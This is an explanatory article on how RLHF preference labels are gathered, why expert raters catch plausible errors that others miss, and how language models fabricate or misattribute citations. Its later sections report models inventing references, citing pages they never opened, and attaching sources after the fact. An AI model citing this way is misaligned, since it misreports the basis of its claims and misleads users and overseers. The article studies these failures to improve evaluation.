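# Why expert evaluators catch errors that non-expert raters miss, and what this does to models trained on preferences

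## How do people's judgments train a model, and who are the people?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict which words come next by training on an enormous amount of text. This makes it fluent but not very good as an assistant, so developers train it again. One standard way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. RLHF is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, as long as people can recognise a good one.

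Raters without specialist knowledge can miss errors that a specialist may notice at once. A legal memo may cite a real case that has nothing to do with the point, or a medical answer may leave out the one group of patients for whom the advice is dangerous. Other readers may see only a clear, well-organised answer. A rater who misses the error still chooses between the answers, and that choice goes into the training data in the same form as an informed one.

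### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in the form that later work adopted. OpenAI built the paper's model, InstructGPT, from the earlier GPT-3. First, contractors wrote good answers to most of some 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types in), and GPT-3 learned to imitate such answers. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. Each pair provides one preference label, which records that a rater judged one answer better than the other.

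A preference label holds very little information. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. The label usually omits the rater's reasons too. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that searched the web and answered with quoted references. Raters could grade the trustworthiness of each source and mark how well each claim was supported, but the researchers trained only on the final verdict, after merging "much better" with "better".

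A second model, the reward model, now learns to predict these labels. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's score is one point higher, it is about 73%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change that chance, so no particular score means "correct" or "good enough".

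To fit the scores, the developer gives the reward model a penalty for each labelled pair, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scored the preferred answer one point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31; if one point lower, 1.31. The developer then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which brings its scores closer to the raters' choices. The pairs where the model and the rater disagree most have the largest effect, and the calculation doesn't take into account whether the rater was right.

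The last stage trains the language model itself, which is called the policy in this role. The policy answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to read the answers, so the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels. The score is a proxy reward, which means it stands in for the quality that people wanted.

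A stand-in can go wrong when the policy wanders into answers unlike any that the raters saw, and so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For prompt x and answer y, the policy earns

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how much drift costs. An answer that has become ten times likelier than it used to be loses about 2.3β. This term, the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), acts as a leash. It depends on how far the policy has moved and takes no account of the direction, so a drift towards confident nonsense costs as much as an equally large drift towards better answers.

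Some developers use the reward model to filter the policy's answers instead of training the policy with it. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the unfiltered model's 68% of the time.

The procedure works, at least in the raters' judgment. InstructGPT's raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons between the largest models. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

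### Who does the judging

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors as raters for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to look for people who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, who handled delicate requests well, and who felt able to spot offensive speech about a range of groups. The criteria did not include knowledge of medicine, law or any other subject. The researchers generally told raters to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, but this helps only if raters recognize that an item requires expertise. Raters also prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness when labelling the training data, an order the researchers reversed for the final evaluation.

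WebGPT's raters had a slower job, averaging about ten minutes per comparison. The 56 contractors mostly had an undergraduate degree or more, and they had passed a paid trial lasting a few hours, in which researchers checked their work by hand. But the questions came almost entirely from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which covers a wider range of topics than any degree. The contractors also didn't have to do independent research, which Nakano and colleagues thought too difficult and subjective to require. They were asked only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim.

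Anthropic's early work gave raters more freedom. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), an analysis of the roles that raters can play, the company's researchers in 2022 chose crowdworkers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", referring to "helpful" and "harmless".

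Ordinary users also rate answers. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they preferred, and many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. As Lambert notes, some developers may train on these clicks while others use them only to compare models. Users know better than any contractor what they wanted, but they asked because they did not know the answer, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the one they get is correct.

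Quality control relies heavily on agreement between raters. In one early project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI estimated how reliable each freelancer was by including items on which several trusted raters had already agreed. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, and so did WebGPT's. Agreement was lower in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, where Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of answers, with "no preference" as a third option. Two raters made the same choice 59% of the time. Such checks expose careless raters, but they don't catch an error that everybody overlooks, because two people who both miss it will agree.

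Raters also seldom leave a question unanswered. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research showing that people readily give opinions they do not hold, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The paper mainly covers questions of value, but the point also applies to a rater who has no idea which of two accounts of a drug interaction is right and may choose the better-written one.

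Since 2025, some of the money has moved towards specialists. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* describes how Elon Musk's company cut generalist "tutors" who worked on its chatbot that September and shifted to hiring specialists. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for this work, places tens of thousands of them in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a condensed matter physicist.

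Generalists still do some of this work, though. PYMNTS also reports that experts make up 30% of the people on Prolific, a British platform, so most are not experts. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Opus 4.8 model, in an excerpt reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers on data platforms, without giving their qualifications. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that xAI had paused its specialist hiring by June 2026. Outsiders can't easily establish how the leading companies now divide the work. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and knows of no open model whose makers have released all of their human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. Papers from 2021 and 2022 therefore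 remain useful sources on who the raters are.

### Where preference labels still matter

For some tasks, developers no longer need human judgments because a computer can check the model's work. It can run code to see whether it passes its tests, or compare the result of a calculation with the known answer, and the policy can learn directly from the outcome. Much of models' recent progress in programming and mathematics has come this way.

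Most professional work offers no such test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's reporting for The Verge, gives the examples of a financial analysis and a piece of advertising copy, neither of which a program can run to check that it works. AI companies have responded by paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, so human judgment is still needed but enters the process earlier. A research report, advice about a lease, or a plan for moving a hospital's records to a new system can't be tested by running it either. A flaw in the plan may not be discovered until months after someone has compared two versions and picked one. Writing and brainstorming, which are open-ended tasks, already made up about 57% of InstructGPT's prompts in 2022. Models now supply some of the preference labels too, but their share in the latest systems is not public.

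### Experts, and errors that no single sentence reveals

Take an invented case. Somebody with flu asks a model what to take, and it answers:

> An adult can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every four to six hours, up to eight tablets a day. A hot lemon flu drink from the pharmacy will help with the blocked nose. One at bedtime, on top of the tablets, should help you sleep better.

Many of these drinks contain paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), so a patient who takes all eight tablets and then the drink can go over the daily limit. The answer doesn't warn about this. A reader who checks it line by line finds nothing to object to, because the dose is right, the drink may well clear the nose, and the bedtime tip sounds sensible.

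A locally plausible error is one that a reader can't detect from any single sentence. Finding it requires noticing an omission, checking an outside source, or comparing distant passages. A misspelt name or an incorrect sum doesn't qualify, because any careful reader can catch it on the page.

Here, an expert is a rater with working knowledge of the answer's specific subject. A pharmacist is an expert on the flu advice. Non-expert raters on that answer include a civil rights attorney paid $400 an hour, someone with a doctorate in history and someone who has rated chatbots for five years, as well as crowdworkers, general contractors and ordinary users. The same rater can therefore be an expert on one answer and a non-expert on the next.

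When experts do better than other raters, knowledge is the obvious explanation, but time and access to sources may also contribute. The pharmacist needs neither, because the ingredients come to mind unprompted. A layperson with the packet could read "paracetamol" on the back. A layperson with half an hour and a search engine might also find it, but only if they knew enough to think of looking up the drink's ingredients. A developer can't learn from a comparison between well-paid specialists with an afternoon to spare and hurried crowdworkers with no sources whether to hire different people, pay the same people for longer, or give them the documents, because knowledge, time and access all differ between the two groups.

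On tasks such as summarising, where everything the answer should contain is in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Raters could check those answers against the source without special knowledge. The result fits the idea that access to the source helps a lot when the error is a mismatch with it, but it is only suggestive, because Ouyang and colleagues did not vary what raters could see. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, even with quoted passages and a decent amount of time. They also thought that checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

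*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on collecting better preference data, comes closest to separating the effects of access and knowledge. Its human raters were not experts in every kind of mathematics and code they had to judge. Reward models trained on their unaided labels did worse than those trained on labels that people and a language model had produced together, and the difference was largest on objective tasks, where a model with tools is good at checking. Some of what looked like a lack of knowledge was evidently a lack of tools, but not all of it, since the project also found prompts for which people outside the field could not easily determine the better answer. Time is the least studied of the three, although *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure and inadequate training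 among the conditions of the job.

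## What do experts find that other readers miss, and how do they find it?

Scientists are especially well placed to judge answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) used this in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* to work out which errors experts find. Two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers, some on aeroacoustics (the study of sound made by moving air) and some on inspecting materials without damaging them. A search program picked out sentences from the papers, and a language model used them to answer the questions. The scientists commented on every answer, then worked with the system's developer, a specialist in language technology, to summarize the problems in short labels.

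The team built a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories from 49 labels. The categories are incorrect answers, hallucinations (invented content, such as a reference to a table that doesn't exist), incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to connect material from different places, formatting problems, and technical failures such as a search that missed the relevant passage. To test the schema, the team recruited ten more scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of experience. These scientists asked the same system 120 questions about their own papers and thought aloud as they read the answers. All seven categories came up again before the scientists had seen the schema.

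The team chose Mixtral-8x7B, a small and already old model, because it could run on an institution's own computers. Its error rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems, though the kinds of error are more likely to carry over.

One answer described how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into regular use. The model gave the place and year of one trial, said that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing, and mentioned the extremes of temperature and humidity the sensors had endured. The scientist found all this accurate, but the answer left out the main trial, which had come first and had produced most of the lessons about improving the array. Anyone relying on the answer would think that testing began later than it did.

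The scientist labelled the answer incomplete and wrong about the order of events. The developer chose "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing", without specifying what was missing. This is a good illustration but weak evidence. According to the paper, both people were labelling the scientist's written comments, so the developer wasn't looking for errors unaided. The developer also used a label for wrong chronology on other answers, and none of the ten later scientists reported that events were out of order.

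Across all 68 answers, the scientists and the developer shared 20 labels, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. Only the scientists complained of vagueness and self-contradiction, while only the developer recorded incomplete definitions and information missing from tables and figures. Both noted ignored sections and small omissions, but only the scientists labeled these as misleading to a reader. The differences seem to reflect the evaluators' interests more than their skill. No crowdworkers or ordinary users took part, so the study doesn't measure how much they would have missed.

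The ten later scientists actively looked for errors. One mixed easy and hard parts in the same question, and another wrote misleading questions to see whether the model would go along with them. All of them compared the answers with the papers and were strict about numbers, tables and equations. A rater who receives two answers to somebody else's question can still check them against a source, but can't design the question to expose errors.

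### Four ways to find an error

The schema groups errors by what is wrong with the answer, but grouping them by how a reader finds them is more useful for deciding who should check an answer. To find most of the errors in the schema's examples, a reader has to open a source, know what should be there, compare distant passages, or recompute something.

Readers can catch some errors by opening the source, without understanding aeroacoustics. The model cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables, and it gave the wrong journals and authors for real references. Even an expert may miss such errors without the documents, because a false page number looks like a correct one.

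Omissions are harder to catch because the page contains nothing to check. One scientist asked a model for the main limitations of a method when it has to represent many satellites. The model wrote sensibly about computing time and complexity but left out what the author considered the central point, that the number of possible combinations of satellites grows exponentially. If each satellite is either visible or hidden, ten of them give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. The paper explained this growth, so a patient outsider could have found the passage, but would also have had to recognise it as the main point. One of the NASA scientists worried that people who had not read a paper closely would never know that the model had ignored an important part of it.

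Knowledge of the subject also helps readers notice mistakes hidden in a question. Another scientist asked about the benefits, in normal operation, of a safety system that activates only in a crash. The model's answer did not point out that a crash is not normal operation. A reader who didn't know when the system activates would have had no reason to object.

Comparing distant passages in an answer takes patience more than expertise. One answer about four papers described a central theme "in all three papers", then used material that appeared only in the fourth. A reader who keeps count can catch this. Five of the ten scientists noticed answers that contradicted themselves, and a careful layperson might have noticed too, at least when the answer was short enough to remember.

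The last check is to recompute the numbers. Any careful reader can redo a sum when all the numbers are on the page, but often they are somewhere else. One model answer gave the difference between a simulation and experiment as up to 16%, when the reference gave differences of 1% to 14%. Because 16% looks plausible, the reader has to look up the correct figure or, if the paper doesn't state it, calculate it from the measurements, which takes some skill as well as access to them.

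Only the search for omissions and hidden mistakes depends mainly on knowing the subject. A layperson with the source and plenty of time could in principle do much of the other checking. But an answer of a few hundred words may contain dozens of details that could be false, and knowing the subject also helps a reader decide which to doubt.

### How mathematicians read a proof

Experts and other readers often differ in time and access to sources as well as in knowledge. A short mathematical proof removes most of the difference in access, because the whole argument is on the page. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave six purported proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. The students were studying mathematics, had earned high grades at school, and had taken two semesters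 of proof-based courses. Each person read alone at a screen, with no time limit, and judged each proof valid or invalid while hidden cameras recorded where they were looking 60 times a second.

| Purported proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
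| 6 (clear mistake) | 0 | 8 |

The mathematicians judged the three proofs with clear mistakes 36 times and never accepted one as correct. The students accepted one in 28 of 54 judgments. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct, was therefore 0% for the mathematicians and 52% for the students, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The first four proofs are attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Proof 4 assumes near the start that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it is supposed to prove. The squaring that follows is correct, and 11 students accepted the proof. Half the students accepted Proof 1, which contains an equation whose two sides equal 16 and 10 when n is 1.

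Total reading time did not differ significantly between the students and the mathematicians, although with only 30 people a modest difference could have gone undetected. The students spent 55% of their time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about the same number of seconds on the formulae (370 for the students and 349 for the mathematicians), but the mathematicians spent longer on the words. In a proof, words such as "suppose" and "therefore" carry much of the logic.

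The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often than the students did, 78.8 times per proof compared with 53.3. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. This makes sense because proofs often leave out warrants. A warrant, a term Inglis and Alcock take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is the reason one statement follows from another. To check a step, a reader has to decide whether it needs a warrant, infer the warrant, and test whether it is true.

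Proof 6, for example, is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes and defines a as their product plus 4. The next step is that a also leaves remainder 1. No reason is given, so the reader has to supply the warrant, which is true: multiplying numbers that leave remainder 1 gives another number that leaves remainder 1 (5 × 13 is 65, or 4 × 16 + 1), and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder.

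The next step in the proof is the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 is divisible by a prime that also leaves remainder 1. None of the primes on the list divides a, so the list must be missing such a prime, which contradicts the supposition.

But the statement about every number is false. If 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 5 + 4 = 9. Nine leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. The rest of the logic is sound, and the theorem is true. The false statement sounds like something from a textbook, and a reader who doesn't try a few numbers has little reason to doubt it.

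To test whether the extra eye movements were related to warrants, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of Proof 6 looked from one line to the line before and back again. They classed six of the steps between lines as needing a warrant and two as not needing one. On average, the mathematicians made 14.9 more of these return trips at the steps that needed a warrant than at those that didn't, and the students made 5.0 more. The gap between the groups may partly reflect the unequal number of steps. The counts appear to be totals, so with six steps in one category and two in the other, anyone who looks back more often at every line will show a bigger difference. The result is consistent with mathematicians searching harder for warrants, but it doesn't establish that they do.

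It also leaves open what the students lacked. They too looked back more at the steps that needed a warrant, so they may have sensed that something was missing but put less effort than the experts into finding it. If so, part of the experts' advantage is a habit, which people can learn faster than a subject. Alcock writes in *How do people read mathematics?* (Oxford University Press) that training students to explain a text to themselves can help them read more like mathematicians and understand proofs better. But understanding a sound proof is a different task from catching a faulty one.

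Warrants matter outside mathematics too. The invented flu advice depends on the unstated warrant that the hot drink and the tablets don't contain the same drug, which the pharmacist knows is false.

Experts can't always describe what they do. In one survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof from a respected journal before reading it line by line. But the mathematicians at Loughborough didn't skim first; on average, they first looked at a proof's last line halfway through their reading time. Critics replied that the proofs were too short to need skimming, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, recorded ten mathematicians reading papers of 4 to 53 pages from their own fields. Apart from a few stray glances, none of them reached the last third of the paper in the first third of their time. Perhaps mathematicians mean something slower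 by "skim". Even so, a developer who wants to copy how experts check answers would do well to both watch and ask them.

### Where the mathematicians disagreed

The mathematicians were unanimous only about the clear mistakes. They accepted Proof 2 and rejected Proof 3, each by seven to five, and split six to six on Proof 5.

Proof 3 shows how an unstated warrant can lead competent readers to disagree. It goes straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is valid because 3 is prime, and the unstated warrant is that a prime number which divides a product must divide one of the factors. Without that warrant the step isn't justified, because it fails for some other numbers. For example, 4 divides 6 × 6 but doesn't divide 6. One reader can accept the warrant as common knowledge, while another can object that the author skipped the whole difficulty.

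Proof 5 derives a standard result, the integral of 1/x, and one step relies on unspecified "properties of e". One mathematician thought the proof was probably valid but saw a lot of assumptions "hidden under the hood". Another wanted to know how the author defined the exponential function and the logarithm, since textbooks usually define them in the opposite order. Other objections, such as one to the muddled order of Proof 2, were closer to complaints about style.

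Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the disagreement. Some mathematicians may have spotted problems that others overlooked, in which case a short conversation should bring them to agree. Or mathematicians may have different standards for how much a proof can leave unsaid, in which case talking may not help. The experiment tested twelve people from one university, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. When a preference label is wrong because one expert overlooked something, a second expert can correct it. But if the experts' standards differ, a majority vote produces a label that partly depends on who voted, even though it looks like a fact about the answer.

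Strictness alone is also a poor sign of expertise. Only 4 of the 18 students accepted Proof 3, a smaller share than among the mathematicians. A rater who rejects many answers may have high standards or may not understand the argument.

### Knowing the fact and still missing the error

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, trace it to experiments by Erickson and Mattson in 1981. The participants knew the relevant facts and had been warned that some questions might be faulty, but 52% of the time they still answered the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong. The illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses in the question.

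One explanation is partial matching. People compare a question with what they remember only until it fits well enough, and Moses fits because he, like Noah, is a figure from the Old Testament. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) likewise attributes the illusion to how closely the wrong word is related to the right one.

To test whether inattention or politeness could also explain the Moses illusion, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, with "can't say" always among the options. The students still answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong with them. Ignorance explains some of this, because a separate group of students knew the underlying facts only about 70% of the time. In later experiments, paying for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly. If the same holds for raters, paying them for accuracy won't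 do much to reduce errors of this kind.

Expertise helps people catch errors, but it doesn't protect them completely. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history faulty questions from both fields, such as one asking in which US state the forty-niners searched for oil (they were looking for gold, in California). The students missed fewer errors in their own field. They still missed some even when the researchers bolded and underlined the wrong word, so they can't simply have skipped over it. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people, including experts, often judge truth by rules of thumb instead of recalling the relevant fact. People use these rules because they usually work.

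Experts use other shortcuts deliberately. According to *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), mathematicians rely on the authority of colleagues who have already read a proof. This is reasonable for a published theorem, but experts can't do it with a language model's new answer because no one has read it before.

Language models often make errors like putting Moses on the Ark. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the model in the NASA study said that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. All of these can happen to light, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction. In another answer, the model interpreted BVI as "boundary value problem", a common term in mathematics, when the scientist was asking about "blade vortex interaction", a source of helicopter noise. The scientists caught both mistakes, but someone who only half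 remembered the subject might well have missed them.

Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people overlooked many faulty questions but were more likely to notice them when such questions were common. If raters of AI answers behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of a model's errors as those errors become rarer.

Readers also miss more errors when text is easy to read, a quality psychologists call fluency. A 2008 experiment by Song and Schwarz, cited by Speckmann and Unkelbach, found that the Moses illusion weakens when a question is harder to process. Awkward sentences seem to make people check them. Language models write smoothly whether or not the content is true, so their writing rarely prompts readers to check it.

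Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem in *Plausibility as Failure*, in which people evaluated several models' answers over three rounds. Fluent wording, tidy structure and plausible citations hid errors, and the evaluators often mixed up criteria that were supposed to be separate, such as correctness and relevance. They relied more on appearances as the tasks became denser, but the researchers also changed the scoring forms between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only reason.

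All ten NASA scientists found, without help, places where the model had misunderstood their papers, but only one set out to check whether the references were correct. The others noticed bad references only by chance, as when one scientist saw mistakes in their own name. Martin-Boyle and colleagues then gave the scientists a checklist of 34 questions based on the schema. By the paper's count, eight scientists now reported false citation details, though its text names only five.

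Martin-Boyle's team credit the checklist with revealing subtle fabrications in general, but their counts by type show a large gain only for fabricated citations. Two scientists used the checklist to find page, table or figure numbers that didn't exist, and nobody used it to find further invented terms or statistics. The scientists always read the answers once before using the checklist, so a second reading without it might have turned up some of the same errors. They also found the checklist tiring.

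The scientists probably missed false citations because checking them takes a different kind of effort. An author can recognize a wrong account of their own experiment from memory, but hardly anyone remembers the page numbers or publication details of the works they cite. To find a false one, they must have some reason to suspect it and then open the source. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that most of the scientists didn't know that models invent references, and that checking each one was too much work in a two-hour session. For this kind of error, a non-expert told to look up every reference might do better than an expert without that instruction.

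## How can a citation look right when its source was never read?

Someone who sees a reference after a claim usually assumes that the source exists, that it backs the claim, and that the writer got the claim from it. Suppose a model writes that beetroot juice lowers blood pressure and cites a paper from 2015. The citation in this invented case can fail in four ways:

- There is no such paper.
- The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, perhaps because it is about blood sugar.
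- The paper supports a weaker claim, for instance that blood pressure fell for a few hours in fifteen healthy men.
- The paper supports the claim in full, but the model already had the claim from its training and attached the paper afterwards.

A reader who looks up the source will find out if it doesn't exist or is about something else. If it supports only a weaker claim, the reader has to read it carefully to notice. If the model wrote the claim first and then added a paper that supports it, the reader can't tell that the model never read the paper.

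### From memory, from search results and from the full text

A model without a search tool writes references the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely words. The format is rigid, so a model that has seen many papers on a topic can easily combine plausible authors, title words and a conference into a reference. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and looked up the 375,440 results in bibliographic databases. Individual models had invented between 14% and 95% of their references.

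A citation to an unread source can look right because its parts are often real. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls citations that mix real and false details chimeric references. One survey paper in his sample credits a method called REPE to Zhang, Chen and Zhao, and gives an identifier in the correct format for the conference it names. REPE exists, but six other people published it, under a different title and at a different conference.

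Models also misstate what real papers found. *MagTrace* (2026) compares ways of answering questions about the magnetic order of materials, meaning the pattern in which their atoms' magnetic moments line up. It gives each a score from 0 to 1 that combines whether the cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. A model working from memory scored 0.43, a model allowed one search 0.81, and a full search agent 0.87. When the model working from memory cited a real paper with a readable abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of 122 citations (17%), compared with 5% for the model allowed one search. Checking only that the cited papers exist would have missed all of these contradictions.

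Searching nearly eliminates invented papers in some fields, but a model can still cite the wrong one. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave models ten biomedical search tools and a set of unsolved research questions. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 identifiers they cited led to no paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim, and another 46.7% led to one that supported it only partially. One model correctly reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. A language model made these judgments, and a second one from a different family put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Jeong has not yet compared either model's judgments with those of medical experts.

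Web addresses are less reliable than these identifiers. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems, including two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with references. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented, though this could include real pages that went offline before the archive saved them. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate, but OpenAI's had one of the lowest (3.5%), so deep research alone doesn't explain the problem.

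A system that retrieves pages will sometimes cite one that has since gone offline. But for four OpenAI models, the archive had no record of any of the dead addresses they cited, which suggests that they wrote these addresses without retrieving anything. The samples were small, at roughly 300 to 400 addresses per model.

A system that searches may still cite a page without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that the research systems Luna and Sol opened between 9% and 30% of the links they cited while writing their reports, depending on the system and the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened less than 4%. In 45 of the 65 reports Luna wrote for one benchmark, it had opened none of the pages it cited.

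These systems wrote mostly from search results. A citation to a page the model never opened can still be correct, because the search result may contain the sentence that supports the claim. But an excerpt can show that a page is on topic and leave out the conditions that limit its findings, so the model may cite the page for more than it supports.

A model can still make citation errors after opening the page. One system, QUEST, opens many of the pages it cites but receives only extracts selected for what it was looking for. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates reports from 14 models and finds that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual support was the weakest point for every provider. When the models searched more, factual accuracy fell, although the links looked as good as before. A model given many documents has more chances to mix them up, and it can also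 confuse them with information from its training. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which OpenAI's deep research agent correctly summarised a real paper on database queries but credited it to Kulkarni, who had published a different, uncited paper on the same subject.

### Precision, recall and faithfulness

Researchers use two measures of whether citations support a text's statements. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the attached statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. A model can raise its precision by citing sources only for its safest statements, and its recall by attaching sources to everything, so either score alone can make its citations look more reliable than they are.

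*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures precision as "citation accuracy" and uses a stricter version of recall called "citation thoroughness". It lists every pair of a statement and a source that supports it, and thoroughness is the share of these pairs that the system cited. In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and there are ten supporting pairs. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

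The study put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Accuracy among the deep research agents ranged from 50% for Gemini to 79% for GPT-5, while GPT-5's ordinary web search reached only 31%. Microsoft's Copilot scored 62% on accuracy but only 13% on thoroughness. GPT-5 also judged whether sources supported the claims, and its verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on a sample of 100), so small differences between systems mean little. These systems are also more than a year old.

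SourceCheckup is an audit of the sources that language models cite in medical answers. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the team generated 1,200 questions like those on medical forums, put them to five leading models, split the answers into statements and checked each one against the sources the model had given. This produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, and most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. A language model did the checking, but it agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a separate discussion of health misinformation, SourceCheckup also found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model could search.

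Neither precision nor recall depends on where the model got the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) address this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, where RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means answering with the help of retrieved documents. They define a citation as faithful if the source was among the documents the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. It can also produce wrong citations, for instance if the model picks a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". Some systems post-rationalise by design, writing the answer first and then searching for support.

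To test for post-rationalisation, the team used Command R+, which its developer, Cohere, had trained to cite retrieved documents. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added each phrase to a different document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase isn't evidence, so a model that relied on evidence should have ignored it. When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55% if it had been cited for something else.

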